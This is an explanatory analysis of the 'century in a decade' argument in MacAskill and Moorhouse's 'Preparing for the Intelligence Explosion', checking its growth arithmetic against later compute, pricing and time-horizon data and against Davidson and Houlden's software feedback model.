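# The "century in a decade" argument in MacAskill and Moorhouse's "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion"

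## What "a century in a decade" means and how the argument runs

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is a paper by William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of the effective altruism movement, and Fin Moorhouse. It appeared on 11 March 2025 on the website of Forethought, a research organisation that, according to its *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?*, works to understand what rapid AI progress will bring and how society could come through it well. MacAskill (2025) submitted a 61-page version to the preprint server arXiv on 17 June. Most of the paper deals with the political and social problems that very fast technological change would cause. Those problems are urgent only if the change is coming, and MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in one long section that it probably is. They expect about a hundred years of technological progress in ten years or less once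 AI can stand in for human researchers.

MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish an intelligence explosion from a technology explosion. An intelligence explosion is a very rapid and sustained rise in what AI systems can collectively do. A technology explosion is a large and sustained rise in the rate at which society as a whole makes technological progress. "A century in a decade" is a claim about the technology explosion, which the intelligence explosion would cause.

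### The thought experiment and the definition

To convey the scale, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask the reader to imagine everything that people discovered and built between 1925 and 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. Physicists would discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb early in 1927. People would first walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have twenty minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. Faster technological progress would not make people think or negotiate faster, so in a variant of the exercise the century runs at its normal pace but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. MacAskill and Moorhouse then apply the exercise to the future and ask what the world of 2125 would look like if it arrived after ten years.

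MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) also define "a century in a decade" numerically, in a footnote to the preprint of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They measure technology by total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. They take 1.25% a year as the normal rate of TFP growth, which is the rate their model of research yields when the number of researchers grows by 4% a year. A hundred years at that rate multiplies TFP by 1.0125<sup>100</sup>, or about 3.5. To fit the same gain into ten years, TFP would have to grow by roughly 13% a year, doubling every five and a half years instead of every 56.

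The thought experiment and the footnote describe slightly different things. MacAskill and Moorhouse use "technological progress" very broadly, to include scientific breakthroughs and other intellectual advances, whereas TFP rises only when the economy gets more output from its inputs. A decade of superb mathematics could be a great deal of progress in the broad sense and hardly raise TFP. They partly acknowledge this in another footnote, where they explain that a sector can shrink as a share of the economy when its productivity rises sharply, so TFP growth can't be inferred directly from the average rate of progress across fields. Their calculations are about TFP, and the claim is precise enough to check in that sense.

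### From AI research effort to faster progress

Research effort is the amount of thinking that goes into research. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI's contribution in human equivalents, meaning the number of remote human researchers needed to match it. Parity is the point at which AI contributes as much research effort as all human researchers together.

The argument starts from a difference in growth rates. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year, because models become cheaper to run and companies keep adding computing power to run them on. Human research effort grows by 4% a year at most. The difference hardly affects the total at first, because AI supplies so little of it. If AI starts with one unit of effort and humans with a hundred, the total rises by 28% in the first year, from 101 to 129. It rises almost sixfold in the second year, to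 733, and more than twentyfold in the third. AI effort overtakes human effort during the second year, and from then on the total grows at nearly the same rate as AI effort. The argument depends more on whether AI effort keeps growing this fast than on the starting ratio, since starting with a tenth as much AI would delay that point by less than nine months.

Progress does not rise in proportion to research effort, because researchers find the easy ideas first and many of them duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that total research effort has to grow about 600-fold over the decade, nearly doubling each year, to produce a century of progress. In their conservative scenario, the largest training runs have stopped growing by the time of parity, and AI does not speed up its own development in a self-reinforcing way. AI research effort still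 grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the parts of research other than thinking, such as laboratory equipment, experiments that must run one after another, and drug trials in humans, would slow progress. They round the requirement up to 1,000-fold, multiply it by ten to allow for these physical limits, and note that even the conservative scenario far exceeds the resulting 10,000-fold. So the claim, unlike many older arguments about an intelligence explosion, does not depend on AI recursively improving itself, though it does depend on the tenfold allowance being large enough.

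The argument also depends on what parity means. The definition above treats parity as a quantity, but in the main text MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe it as AI being able to do "almost all the research-relevant cognitive work that humans can". AI could reach parity in the first sense without reaching it in the second. For example, it might double the world's research output by doing enormous amounts of coding, data analysis and proof-checking while people still choose the questions and judge the answers. Total effort would not then go on to grow at the AI rate, because the work left to people would hold it back. The step from parity to an explosion therefore needs the second, more demanding sense.

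### "600 times faster"

MacAskill and Moorhouse express the difference in growth rates as a single ratio. In their summary, they write that AI cognitive labour grows "more than 500x faster" than human cognitive labour, and in their detailed estimates the figure is 600. AI cognitive labour grows 25-fold a year, an increase of 2,400%, which is 600 times the 4% annual growth of human cognitive labour. This ratio is unrelated to the 600-fold growth in effort that a century in a decade requires.

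The division is correct, but the result depends on measuring growth over a year. Over one month, the same two trends give increases of about 31% and 0.33%, so AI effort grows 94 times faster. Over a decade, the ratio is about 200 trillion. The ratio varies this much with the period whenever growth compounds and one of the rates is very large.

Logarithmic growth rates avoid this defect because they add up evenly over time. The natural logarithm of 25 is 3.22 and that of 1.04 is 0.039, so AI research effort grows about 82 times as fast as human effort, whatever the unit of time. Doubling times make the same ratio more intuitive, since AI research effort doubles every 2.6 months and human effort every 18 years or slightly less. The table applies both measures to the paper's growth rates and compares each rate with human growth of 4% a year.

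| Rate of growth in AI research effort | Ratio of yearly percentages | Ratio of logarithmic rates | Doubling time of AI effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25-fold a year (current trend; also the aggressive scenario after parity) | 600 | 82 | 2.6 months |
| 12-fold (coming decade, no software feedback loop) | 275 | 63 | 3.3 months |
| 50-fold (coming decade, with a software feedback loop) | 1,225 | 100 | 2.1 months |
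| 5-fold (conservative scenario after parity) | 100 | 41 | 5.2 months |

In a software feedback loop (the second and third rows), AI improves AI algorithms and the better AI then improves them further, without additional chips.

A ratio of 82 is still enormous, and the argument still holds after the correction. But the choice of measure can change the conclusion. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that even if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100, total research effort would still grow far more rapidly than before. This is true if the slowdown divides the annual growth rate by 100, since 2,400% becomes 24%, which is six times the human rate. But if each doubling takes 100 times as long, AI effort would double every 21 or 22 years, more slowly than human effort does now, and there would be essentially no acceleration.

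The safety margin should be measured against the growth that a century in a decade requires, which is total effort doubling about once a year, rather than against human growth. At 25-fold growth AI effort doubles 4.6 times a year, and in the conservative scenario 2.3 times. The current pace could therefore drop to a little over a fifth of its level, and the conservative one to somewhat under half, and the calculation would still work if physical limits are ignored. This is a real margin, but far smaller than "600 times" suggests. Readers do pick up the larger ratios to human growth. The forum essay *the next decades will plausibly be completely insane*, for example, repeats the conservative estimate as AI research capabilities growing "100 times as quickly" as human ones.

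Another complaint about the comparison is that the two rates measure different things. The AI rate includes every gain from better hardware and software, while the human rate leaves out the better computers and instruments that make each researcher more productive. This is fair, but it does not change much. If human research effort grew by 10% a year once better tools were included, the logarithmic ratio would still be 34, down from 82.

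### When the decade starts, and on what conditions

In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse define the decade as a period of ten years "that begins soon after human-AI parity", rather than in 2025. They also allow for lags of a few years before extra research effort turns into technology, which would delay the century of progress but not cancel it. The parity condition is easy to overlook because it is in a footnote, while the thought experiment in the opening pages has a start date. One online commentator dated the prediction to 2035, then corrected it after another reader asked where the year came from.

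The claim also assumes what the paper calls "a default path", on which developers keep scaling AI and there is no collective agreement to slow down. A reader objected that the whole paper treats an intelligence explosion as inevitable. Moorhouse replied, in the Effective Altruism Forum thread on *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), that most of its points are conditional on such an explosion happening. He added that he and MacAskill should perhaps have stressed more that pausing is an option.

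After taking physical limits into account, MacAskill and Moorhouse call a century of progress in a decade, or far more, "more likely than not", and a paragraph later they write that on the default path it "seems likely". Both statements are about what happens after AI reaches parity. The chance that this progress happens by a particular date is lower, because it also depends on AI reaching parity early enough. Forethought's announcement of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* blurs this distinction and makes the argument sound firmer than it is in the paper. After describing a century of developments in ten years, Forethought writes, "This is in fact what we should expect to see", and adds that the acceleration may well begin "before the decade is out".

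Not every field would speed up tenfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains where researchers can make much of their progress by reasoning or simulation, as in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development. The gap between progress in the broad sense and TFP is awkward here, because pure mathematics, one of the fields that would gain most, affects measured output only slowly and indirectly.

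### Two versions of the text

The two versions of "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" differ on when AI will match the best human performance at research, which the argument's timing depends on. In the June 2025 preprint, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider it "fairly likely" that this will happen "within the coming years". The version now on Forethought's website changes this to "within the coming decade or two". Both versions also state that parity will probably come within two decades, so the web wording fits that statement better and sounds slightly less urgent.

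Other passages on the website are more cautious too. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that scaling alone "might very plausibly" start to yield less and less impressive results, and that the returns to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, seem to be falling faster than before. They add that a high score on a test of PhD-level science questions does not mean that a model is close to replacing a PhD-level researcher. They also say that they expect a significant fraction of AI to work on research, but not most of it. The growth rates and scenarios are the same in both versions.

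The web text is probably later than the preprint, although it has the earlier date. The preprint, submitted in June, still lists as "forthcoming" a study that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published on 19 March, so MacAskill seems to have uploaded an early draft. It is less clear when the web text was revised. The page still has its original date, 11 March 2025, and doesn't explain the change. On 18 March a reader noted in the forum thread that footnote 154 on the website was footnote 152 in the PDF, so the two texts had diverged within a week. But the softened sentences have no footnotes and could have been changed later. The closest thing to a reason for the change is Moorhouse's remark to a critic that short timelines looked less likely to him than they had six months or a year earlier.

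## How fast the inputs to AI are growing

MacAskill and Moorhouse derive their figure of 25-fold growth in AI research effort from several trends. Developers spend more computing power on training each generation of models, and better algorithms get more capability from the same computing power. Models of a given ability also get cheaper to run, and companies buy more chips to run them on. The table compares the paper's yearly rates with the latest measurements.

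| Input | Rate in the paper | Latest measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.5x | 5x |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3x | about 6x, probably including some post-training gains |
| Post-training improvements | 3x | no separate figure |
| Inference efficiency | 10x | 13x (fall in the price of a given test score) |
| Inference compute | 2.5x | 2.5x (chips sold per quarter); 4.6x (capacity to run AI agents) |

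### Training better models

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. MacAskill and Moorhouse put its growth at 4.5x a year, a rate they take from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models and chips. That rate covers notable large training runs since 2010. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a current figure of 5x a year for frontier language models since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total. These rates are uncertain because developers publish little about their compute and Epoch AI has to infer much of it. For 2022 to 2024 alone, Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval ran from 1.5x to 11.8x a year.

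Algorithmic efficiency rises when a new method reaches the same performance with less training compute. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a rate of 3x a year, from earlier research on language models. Combined with 4.5x annual growth in training compute, this gives 13.5x annual growth in effective training compute, which they state as "over 10x". They illustrate the scale by comparing GPT-2 with GPT-4, which OpenAI released about four years later. GPT-4 used about 10,000 times as much training compute, and better algorithms added a further factor of 5 to 50. Four years at 3x would have given a factor of about 80, so algorithmic progress in this example was slower than the average rate.

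*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain at about 6x a year. It uses a statistical model that places AI models and benchmarks on one numerical scale to compare models that never took the same tests. Benchmarks test finished models, so this estimate probably includes some of the improvements that developers make after pretraining.

MacAskill and Moorhouse count those improvements separately. Post-training includes better prompting, access to tools and teaching a model to reason at length before it answers. Their rate of 3x a year is an informal estimate from the safety policy of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They leave it out of the 25-fold figure but note that including it would raise the total to 75-fold. That total looks too high, because post-training and algorithmic efficiency together would then improve software 9x a year, while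 Ho and colleagues found about 6x.

### Running more copies

Inference efficiency is how cheaply a model of a given ability can run. In late 2022 OpenAI charged $20 for GPT-3.5 to process a million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. By early 2025 a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, for about $0.04. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe this as a 500-fold drop in under three years, or around 10x a year. The drop took about two and a quarter years, which would make it about 15x a year. The 10x figure is a cautious round number, but it rests on one pair of models and one test.

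*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) provides newer and broader evidence. Roodman and Bye tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The price fell 13x a year on average, with 7x to 10x for games and 16x to 19x for mathematics. It fell fastest just after a model first reached a score, at 75x a year, and slowed to 4.7x a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. Such premiums make prices an imperfect guide to efficiency. Another reason is that AI companies have been selling at a loss, as the reader Nils Lehr pointed out under the article.

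MacAskill and Moorhouse had no direct data on inference compute, the computing power available to run trained models. They started from the total computing power of Nvidia's chips, which had grown about 2.3x a year since 2019, and assumed that the split between training and inference stays constant. They rounded up to 2.5x, partly because the Nvidia figure leaves out Google's chips. This estimate has held up well. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has also grown 2.5x a year since 2024, after growing about 6x in 2023.

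However, raw arithmetic speed understates what the newer chips can do. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, measured how much work AI agents could do on existing chips. That capacity grew 4.6× in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6×.

### From 10 and 2.5 to 25

If a model of a given ability comes to need only a tenth as much computing power to run, and companies have 2.5 times as much computing power to run it on, they can run 25 times as many copies, which is where the 25-fold figure comes from. The figure assumes that research keeps a constant share of inference compute, and that 25 times as many AI researchers contribute 25 times as much. The share could well fall, since research competes with paying customers for compute. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply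 them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that 25 is an underestimate, because it is calculated as if all progress went into running more copies and none into making them smarter. They cite a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat "the world", a team of tens of thousands of voters advised by four world-class players. They add that in some fields the best researchers are hundreds of times more productive than their peers. This is a good reason to think the true figure is higher, but they do not try to estimate how much higher.

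Multiplying the fall in prices by the growth in inference compute overstates growth because it counts hardware gains twice. Better chips account for part of the fall in prices and also for part of the 2.5x growth in inference compute, which measures operations per second, not the number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the performance of AI chips per dollar has risen 1.49x a year since 2023. Dividing the 13x fall in prices by 1.49 leaves 8.7x for everything other than chips, and multiplying that by 2.5 gives about 22x. The correction is modest, and the newer price data make up for most of it. Multiplying 13 by Li's 4.6, which gives 60x, would be a worse mistake because the chip improvements that lift Li's figure above 2.6 also lower prices.

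A more serious weakness is how MacAskill and Moorhouse convert training gains into cheaper copies. They support the 10x price trend with a rule of thumb that doubling effective training compute roughly halves the cost of running a model of a given ability, but in the footnote they derive a weaker rule. Training compute is proportional to model size times the amount of training data, and developers get the best results by scaling both together. A model half the size, trained on half the data, takes a quarter of the compute to train but still costs half as much to run. Effective training compute therefore has to rise fourfold to halve running costs. On this rule, a 10x gain in effective training compute makes models only √10, or about 3.2, times cheaper to run, and AI research effort grows about 8x a year.

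The same footnote cites an experiment on a simple board game, in which ten times as much training reduced the computation needed during play about fifteenfold. That result supports the rule in the main text, but the weaker rule comes from language models, which are the subject of the argument.

| Calculation | Yearly growth in AI research effort |
|---|---|
| 10 × 2.5 (the paper's figure) | 25x |
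| 13 ÷ 1.49 × 2.5 (latest prices, counting chip gains once) | 22x |
| √30 × 2.5 (weaker rule, with the latest training rates of 5x and 6x) | 14x |
| √10 × 2.5 (weaker rule, with the paper's 10x) | 8x |
| 4.7 ÷ 1.49 × 2.5 (prices two years after a model first reaches a score) | 8x |

Prices have so far fallen faster than they would under the weaker rule, probably partly because developers train small models on far more data than the rule calls for, which costs more at first but makes every later use cheaper. But the last row of the table shows that once an ability is two years old, its price falls at almost exactly the weaker rule's rate, which is a reason not to extend the early price falls over a decade. The match is partly luck, but 8x is still the safer figure for a fixed level of ability over many years, and anything above it depends on models also getting smarter.

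Growth of 8x a year is still a doubling every four months. That is about three times the pace that a century in a decade requires, down from 4.6 times before the correction, so the argument still holds, but by a smaller margin.

### Anthropic's compute disclosure

In December 2026 Anthropic gave outsiders a reason to doubt their estimates of the compute used to train its models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. That limit covers post-training as well as pretraining, according to the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in capabilities.

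This is surprisingly little compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. Three years of growth at 4.5x a year would have brought the largest training runs to about 2 × 10<sup>27</sup>, roughly twenty times Anthropic's ceiling. The comparison is rough, because "most" allows exceptions and the trend tracks the largest runs in the industry. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of this kind, argued that Anthropic's biggest models could still have exceeded 10<sup>26</sup>. But after the disclosure he halved his estimate of the hardware used to train the Claude Opus 4 models, which he had previously put at 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

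Anthropic may also be unusual. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, stated that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot see their data.

Limited disclosure of training compute makes the split between compute and algorithms more uncertain than their product. Outsiders can test what a model does, but they have to guess how much compute trained it. If they guess too high, they credit compute with progress that came from algorithms. Suppose their estimates for the newest models are three times too high and they measure the trend over three years. Training compute would then have grown about 3.5x a year, not 5x, and algorithmic efficiency nearly 9x, not 6x. Effective training compute, the product of the two, would still have grown 30x a year. The estimate of AI research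 effort depends on that product, so it would not change.

Even the product is an imperfect guide to ability. Kaplan's data include pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) recounts that three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. So post-training can improve a model a lot by itself, although we can't confirm the 3x rate from an index score. By contrast, METR estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell four to ten times faster in 2026 than in 2022 to 2025, without a matching acceleration in its models' abilities.

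### Limits to growth and two scenarios for the decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest training runs to grow by a further factor of about 10,000 before developers run short of electricity. At a growth rate of 4.5x a year, that would take about six years. Chip production, training data and delays in moving data between chips could also stop this growth.

This list omits money, which may matter as much as power. Epoch AI finds that the cost of frontier training runs grows 3.5x a year. At the current rates Epoch reports, a 10,000-fold increase in compute would take a little under six years and multiply the cost by about 1,300. A developer whose training run costs $100 million today would need $130 billion for one at the end of that period.

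Chip supply is another constraint. Training compute has been growing 5x a year, while the computing power of new chips has grown only 2.5x, so the largest runs have had to use a bigger share of the world's chips or last longer. Neither trend can continue for long. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) identify high-bandwidth memory as the current bottleneck in chip production. They still estimate that the hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's best models.

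MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for such limits in two scenarios for the coming decade, which are separate from the conservative and aggressive scenarios that start at parity. In both, training compute and inference compute each grow 10,000-fold, an average of 2.5x a year. The scenarios differ only in algorithmic efficiency, which grows much faster in the rapid scenario because of a software feedback loop. The last row of the table shows both scenarios recalculated with the weaker rule for turning training gains into copies that need less compute to run.

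| Growth over ten years | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10<sup>4</sup> | 10<sup>4</sup> |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 10<sup>3</sup> | 10<sup>9</sup> |
| Inference compute | 10<sup>4</sup> | 10<sup>4</sup> |
| AI research effort | 10<sup>11</sup> (12x a year) | 10<sup>17</sup> (50x a year) |
| AI research effort, weaker rule | 3 × 10<sup>7</sup> (5.6x a year) | 3 × 10<sup>10</sup> (11x a year) |

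For the rapid scenario, the paper's main text gives 10<sup>16</sup>, but its table gives 10<sup>17</sup>. The table is right. In the text, MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply a ten-million-fold gain by a further million and get a trillion instead of ten trillion.

The weaker rule lowers the projection by several orders of magnitude, but AI research effort still doubles about two and a half times a year in the moderate scenario.

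The algorithmic part of the moderate scenario is the least secure. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that algorithms keep improving in the same proportion to training compute as before, so that when compute stops at 10,000-fold, algorithms stop at about 1,000-fold. The result is therefore extremely sensitive to the split between compute and algorithms, which Kaplan's disclosure has put in doubt. With the latest rates of 5x for compute and 6x for algorithms, the same formula gives about 28,000-fold. With the adjusted rates of 3.5x and 9x, it gives almost nine million. The nine million figure isn't credible, but such a wide range shows that the 1,000-fold figure has little value as a forecast.

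There is also less reason now to tie algorithms to the size of the largest run. Kaplan argues that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a single run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the disclosure. A power limit on giant training runs would then matter less than MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose. But Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Progress in algorithms would still depend on the total supply of chips. The split is blurred further because some algorithms bring large gains only in large training runs, as Davidson (2026) discusses in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*

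The disclosure weakens the case for the rapid scenario, however. MacAskill and Moorhouse see plenty of room for better algorithms because they estimate that language models learn roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than people. They compare the roughly 10<sup>24</sup> operations that a human brain performs by adulthood with 10<sup>29</sup> for a future GPT-6, which they assume would match a person. If a model could match a person with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the gap would be only a hundredfold, and most of the billion-fold gain in the rapid scenario would have to come from learning far more efficiently than the brain does. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is possible, since evolution could use only the algorithms that biological tissue can run, but the comparison with people no longer provides much of the evidence.

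### Deliberate delays in 2026

All of these projections assume that developers train new models as soon as they can. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. If effective training compute grows 30x a year, it grows by a factor of about 1.5 in six weeks. The postponement slows AI progress by less than this factor suggests, because smaller experiments and other companies' work can continue.

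A lasting restriction on research would do more. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies move most of their computing power from capabilities research to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. A delay before parity would only postpone the start of the accelerated decade. To slow progress within the decade, companies would have to keep the cap after parity, when AI does much of the restricted research.

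## When AI matches human researchers, and whether it then speeds up its own development

The accelerated decade begins soon after AI can do almost all the thinking that research involves. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to reach that point within two decades and think it could happen in a matter of years. They point to how quickly models have improved on tests, and to the room for at least one more leap in effective training compute as large as the one from GPT-2, which could barely answer basic questions, to GPT-4. They do not calculate a date from the growth of compute and algorithms. A software feedback loop could add another leap of roughly the same size.

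### The evidence for parity

GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions. About 18 months later, the best models outscored experts. By early 2025, models also beat all but the very best competitive programmers, and they matched specialists on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning optimisation problems, when the time limit was no more than about four hours.

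MacAskill and Moorhouse base their forecast on the length of task that a model can complete. METR times human experts on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR calls this length the model's 50% time horizon in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The time horizon of frontier models had been doubling about every seven months, and MacAskill and Moorhouse project that within three to six years models will automate many tasks that take experts up to a month.

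The projection can be checked by starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of early 2025, which had a horizon of around 50 minutes. A working month of 167 hours is 200 times as long, or 7.6 doublings. At seven months each, those doublings take about four and a half years, until the second half of 2029. The horizon has since grown faster. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which would bring month-long tasks forward to autumn 2027.

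The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, also shows fast progress. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic estimated that its models' scores had risen by 15.5 points per year before Claude Opus 4.5 and by 28.8 points per year from then on. But a point on the index does not correspond to any number of human researchers, so the trend provides little evidence about how close AI is to matching them.

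Time horizons have a similar problem because they are measured mostly on tasks that a computer can mark. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are small tests, but choosing what to study and judging whether an argument works are a large part of research.

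AI models show the same weakness in ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its capabilities index. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that pass automated tests.

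Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google collected on their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from Naam's method of converting capability scores into horizons. A constant 33-fold gap would also mean a delay of only five doublings, or 20 months at the current pace. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, which would mean that horizons on real work are growing more slowly than the extrapolated ones.

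Even if an AI model were as good as the best human researchers, total AI research effort would not immediately match human research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI might start with the equivalent of 100,000 expert researchers, compared with about ten million human researchers. Closing that hundredfold gap would take 17 months if AI research effort grew 25-fold a year, or 27 months at a more conservative 8-fold a year.

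### How a software feedback loop works

A software feedback loop need not lead to runaway progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of AI researchers that produce successors with twice their performance, but those successors then achieve only a 1.5-fold improvement, so progress jumps and then fades.

Whether the speed-up fades depends on the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of software adds enough research effort to make the next doubling come sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse have no takeoff model of their own, but they draw on work by Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought to put the chance of acceleration at "roughly even".

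Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, built a fuller model. It starts when AI can fully automate AI research, which they define as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The number of chips then stays constant. Leaving out constants, the model has three equations:

- dS/dt = R<sup>λ</sup> × S<sup>1−β</sup>
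- R = L<sup>α</sup> × C<sup>1−α</sup>
- L = S

S is the level of software, measured by how many copies of an AI the same chips can run, with smarter or faster thinking counted as extra copies. R is the total research input, combining the AI's thinking, L, with the computing power for experiments, C. The exponent λ is below 1 because researchers working in parallel get in one another's way, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find. In the third equation, L rises with S because better software means more thinking, which completes the feedback loop.

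The equations imply that each doubling of S multiplies the time for the next one by 2<sup>p(1/r−1)</sup>, where p = λα and r = λα/β. Davidson and Houlden use middle values of 0.6 for λ, 0.5 for α and 0.25 for β, so p is 0.3 and r is 1.2. They assume that software has recently doubled every three months and that full automation makes this eight times faster, so the first doubling takes 11.4 days. The table shows the next doublings for three values of r, ignoring any upper limit on software.

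| r | Change in doubling time at each step | First four doublings, in days | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | −11% | 11.4, 10.1, 9.0, 7.9 | 70 days |
| 1.2 | −3% | 11.4, 11.0, 10.6, 10.3 | 98 days |
| 0.6 | +15% | 11.4, 13.1, 15.1, 17.3 | 230 days |

At the recent pace, a thousandfold improvement in software (ten doublings) would take 30 months. Even with r well below 1, it would happen about four times as fast, and the pace would return to normal only after 15 doublings. For the first year or so, the initial speed-up matters more than whether r is above 1.

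That speed-up is one of the model's three main parameters. Davidson and Houlden let it vary from 2x to 32x, with a median of 8x, based partly on a survey of five AI researchers who expected overall AI progress to become 2 to 20 times faster. The second parameter, r, varies from 0.4 to 3.6 and has an almost 60% chance of exceeding 1. The third is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, which they put at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. In the model, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches this ceiling. If r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude away, r drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance, so the acceleration ends after software has improved roughly 70-fold.

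Davidson and Houlden then ran the model many times with different values. They estimate about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress will happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that ten years of progress will. Chips supplied half of recent progress but do not improve in the model, so three years of overall progress in one year requires six years' worth of software progress. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and warn that it probably overstates the intelligence explosion if weaker AI has already found the easy improvements.

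### Do experiments hold the loop back?

Researchers test ideas about AI by training models, which requires chips, so a company with far more researchers but no extra chips might gain little. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, cited by Davidson and Houlden, argued in 2025 that a software explosion is unlikely to continue past a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

The key parameter is the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Davidson and Houlden set it to 1. If thinking and computing power have equal weight, 900 times as much thinking multiplies the research input by 30. At an elasticity of 0.5, the same increase less than doubles the research input, as would any larger increase. No company has ever had 900 times as many researchers for the same chips, so any value chosen for that extreme is a guess.

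There are good replies, though. Automated researchers could run smaller experiments, choose them better and make fewer mistakes. Human AI researchers interviewed for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, thought that with a tenth of the computing power they would progress only 40% more slowly. Davidson and Houlden also observe that the most important experiments use almost as much computing power as training the largest models. Developers can run no more of these experiments than before, because the computing power needed to train the largest models has grown as fast as the supply of chips, yet software has kept improving.

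Another objection is that some algorithms work only in larger training runs than were previously possible. Growth in computing power has kept making larger runs possible, but this would stop with a fixed number of chips. Davidson and Houlden correct for this when they estimate r. They start with r at 1.4, based on image-recognition models, and raise it to 4 because better training methods also make models smarter and post-training helps too. They then lower it to 3 for the lack of growth in experiments, to 1.7 for the fixed scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns worsen as software improves.

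The reduction from 3 to 1.7 depends on two estimates of how quickly image-recognition models became more efficient. Epoch AI found a doubling time of 9 months, while OpenAI, which held performance fixed, found 16 months. If OpenAI had found 19 months, the median r would have been 1. So this evidence can't support much more than a "roughly even" chance of acceleration.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

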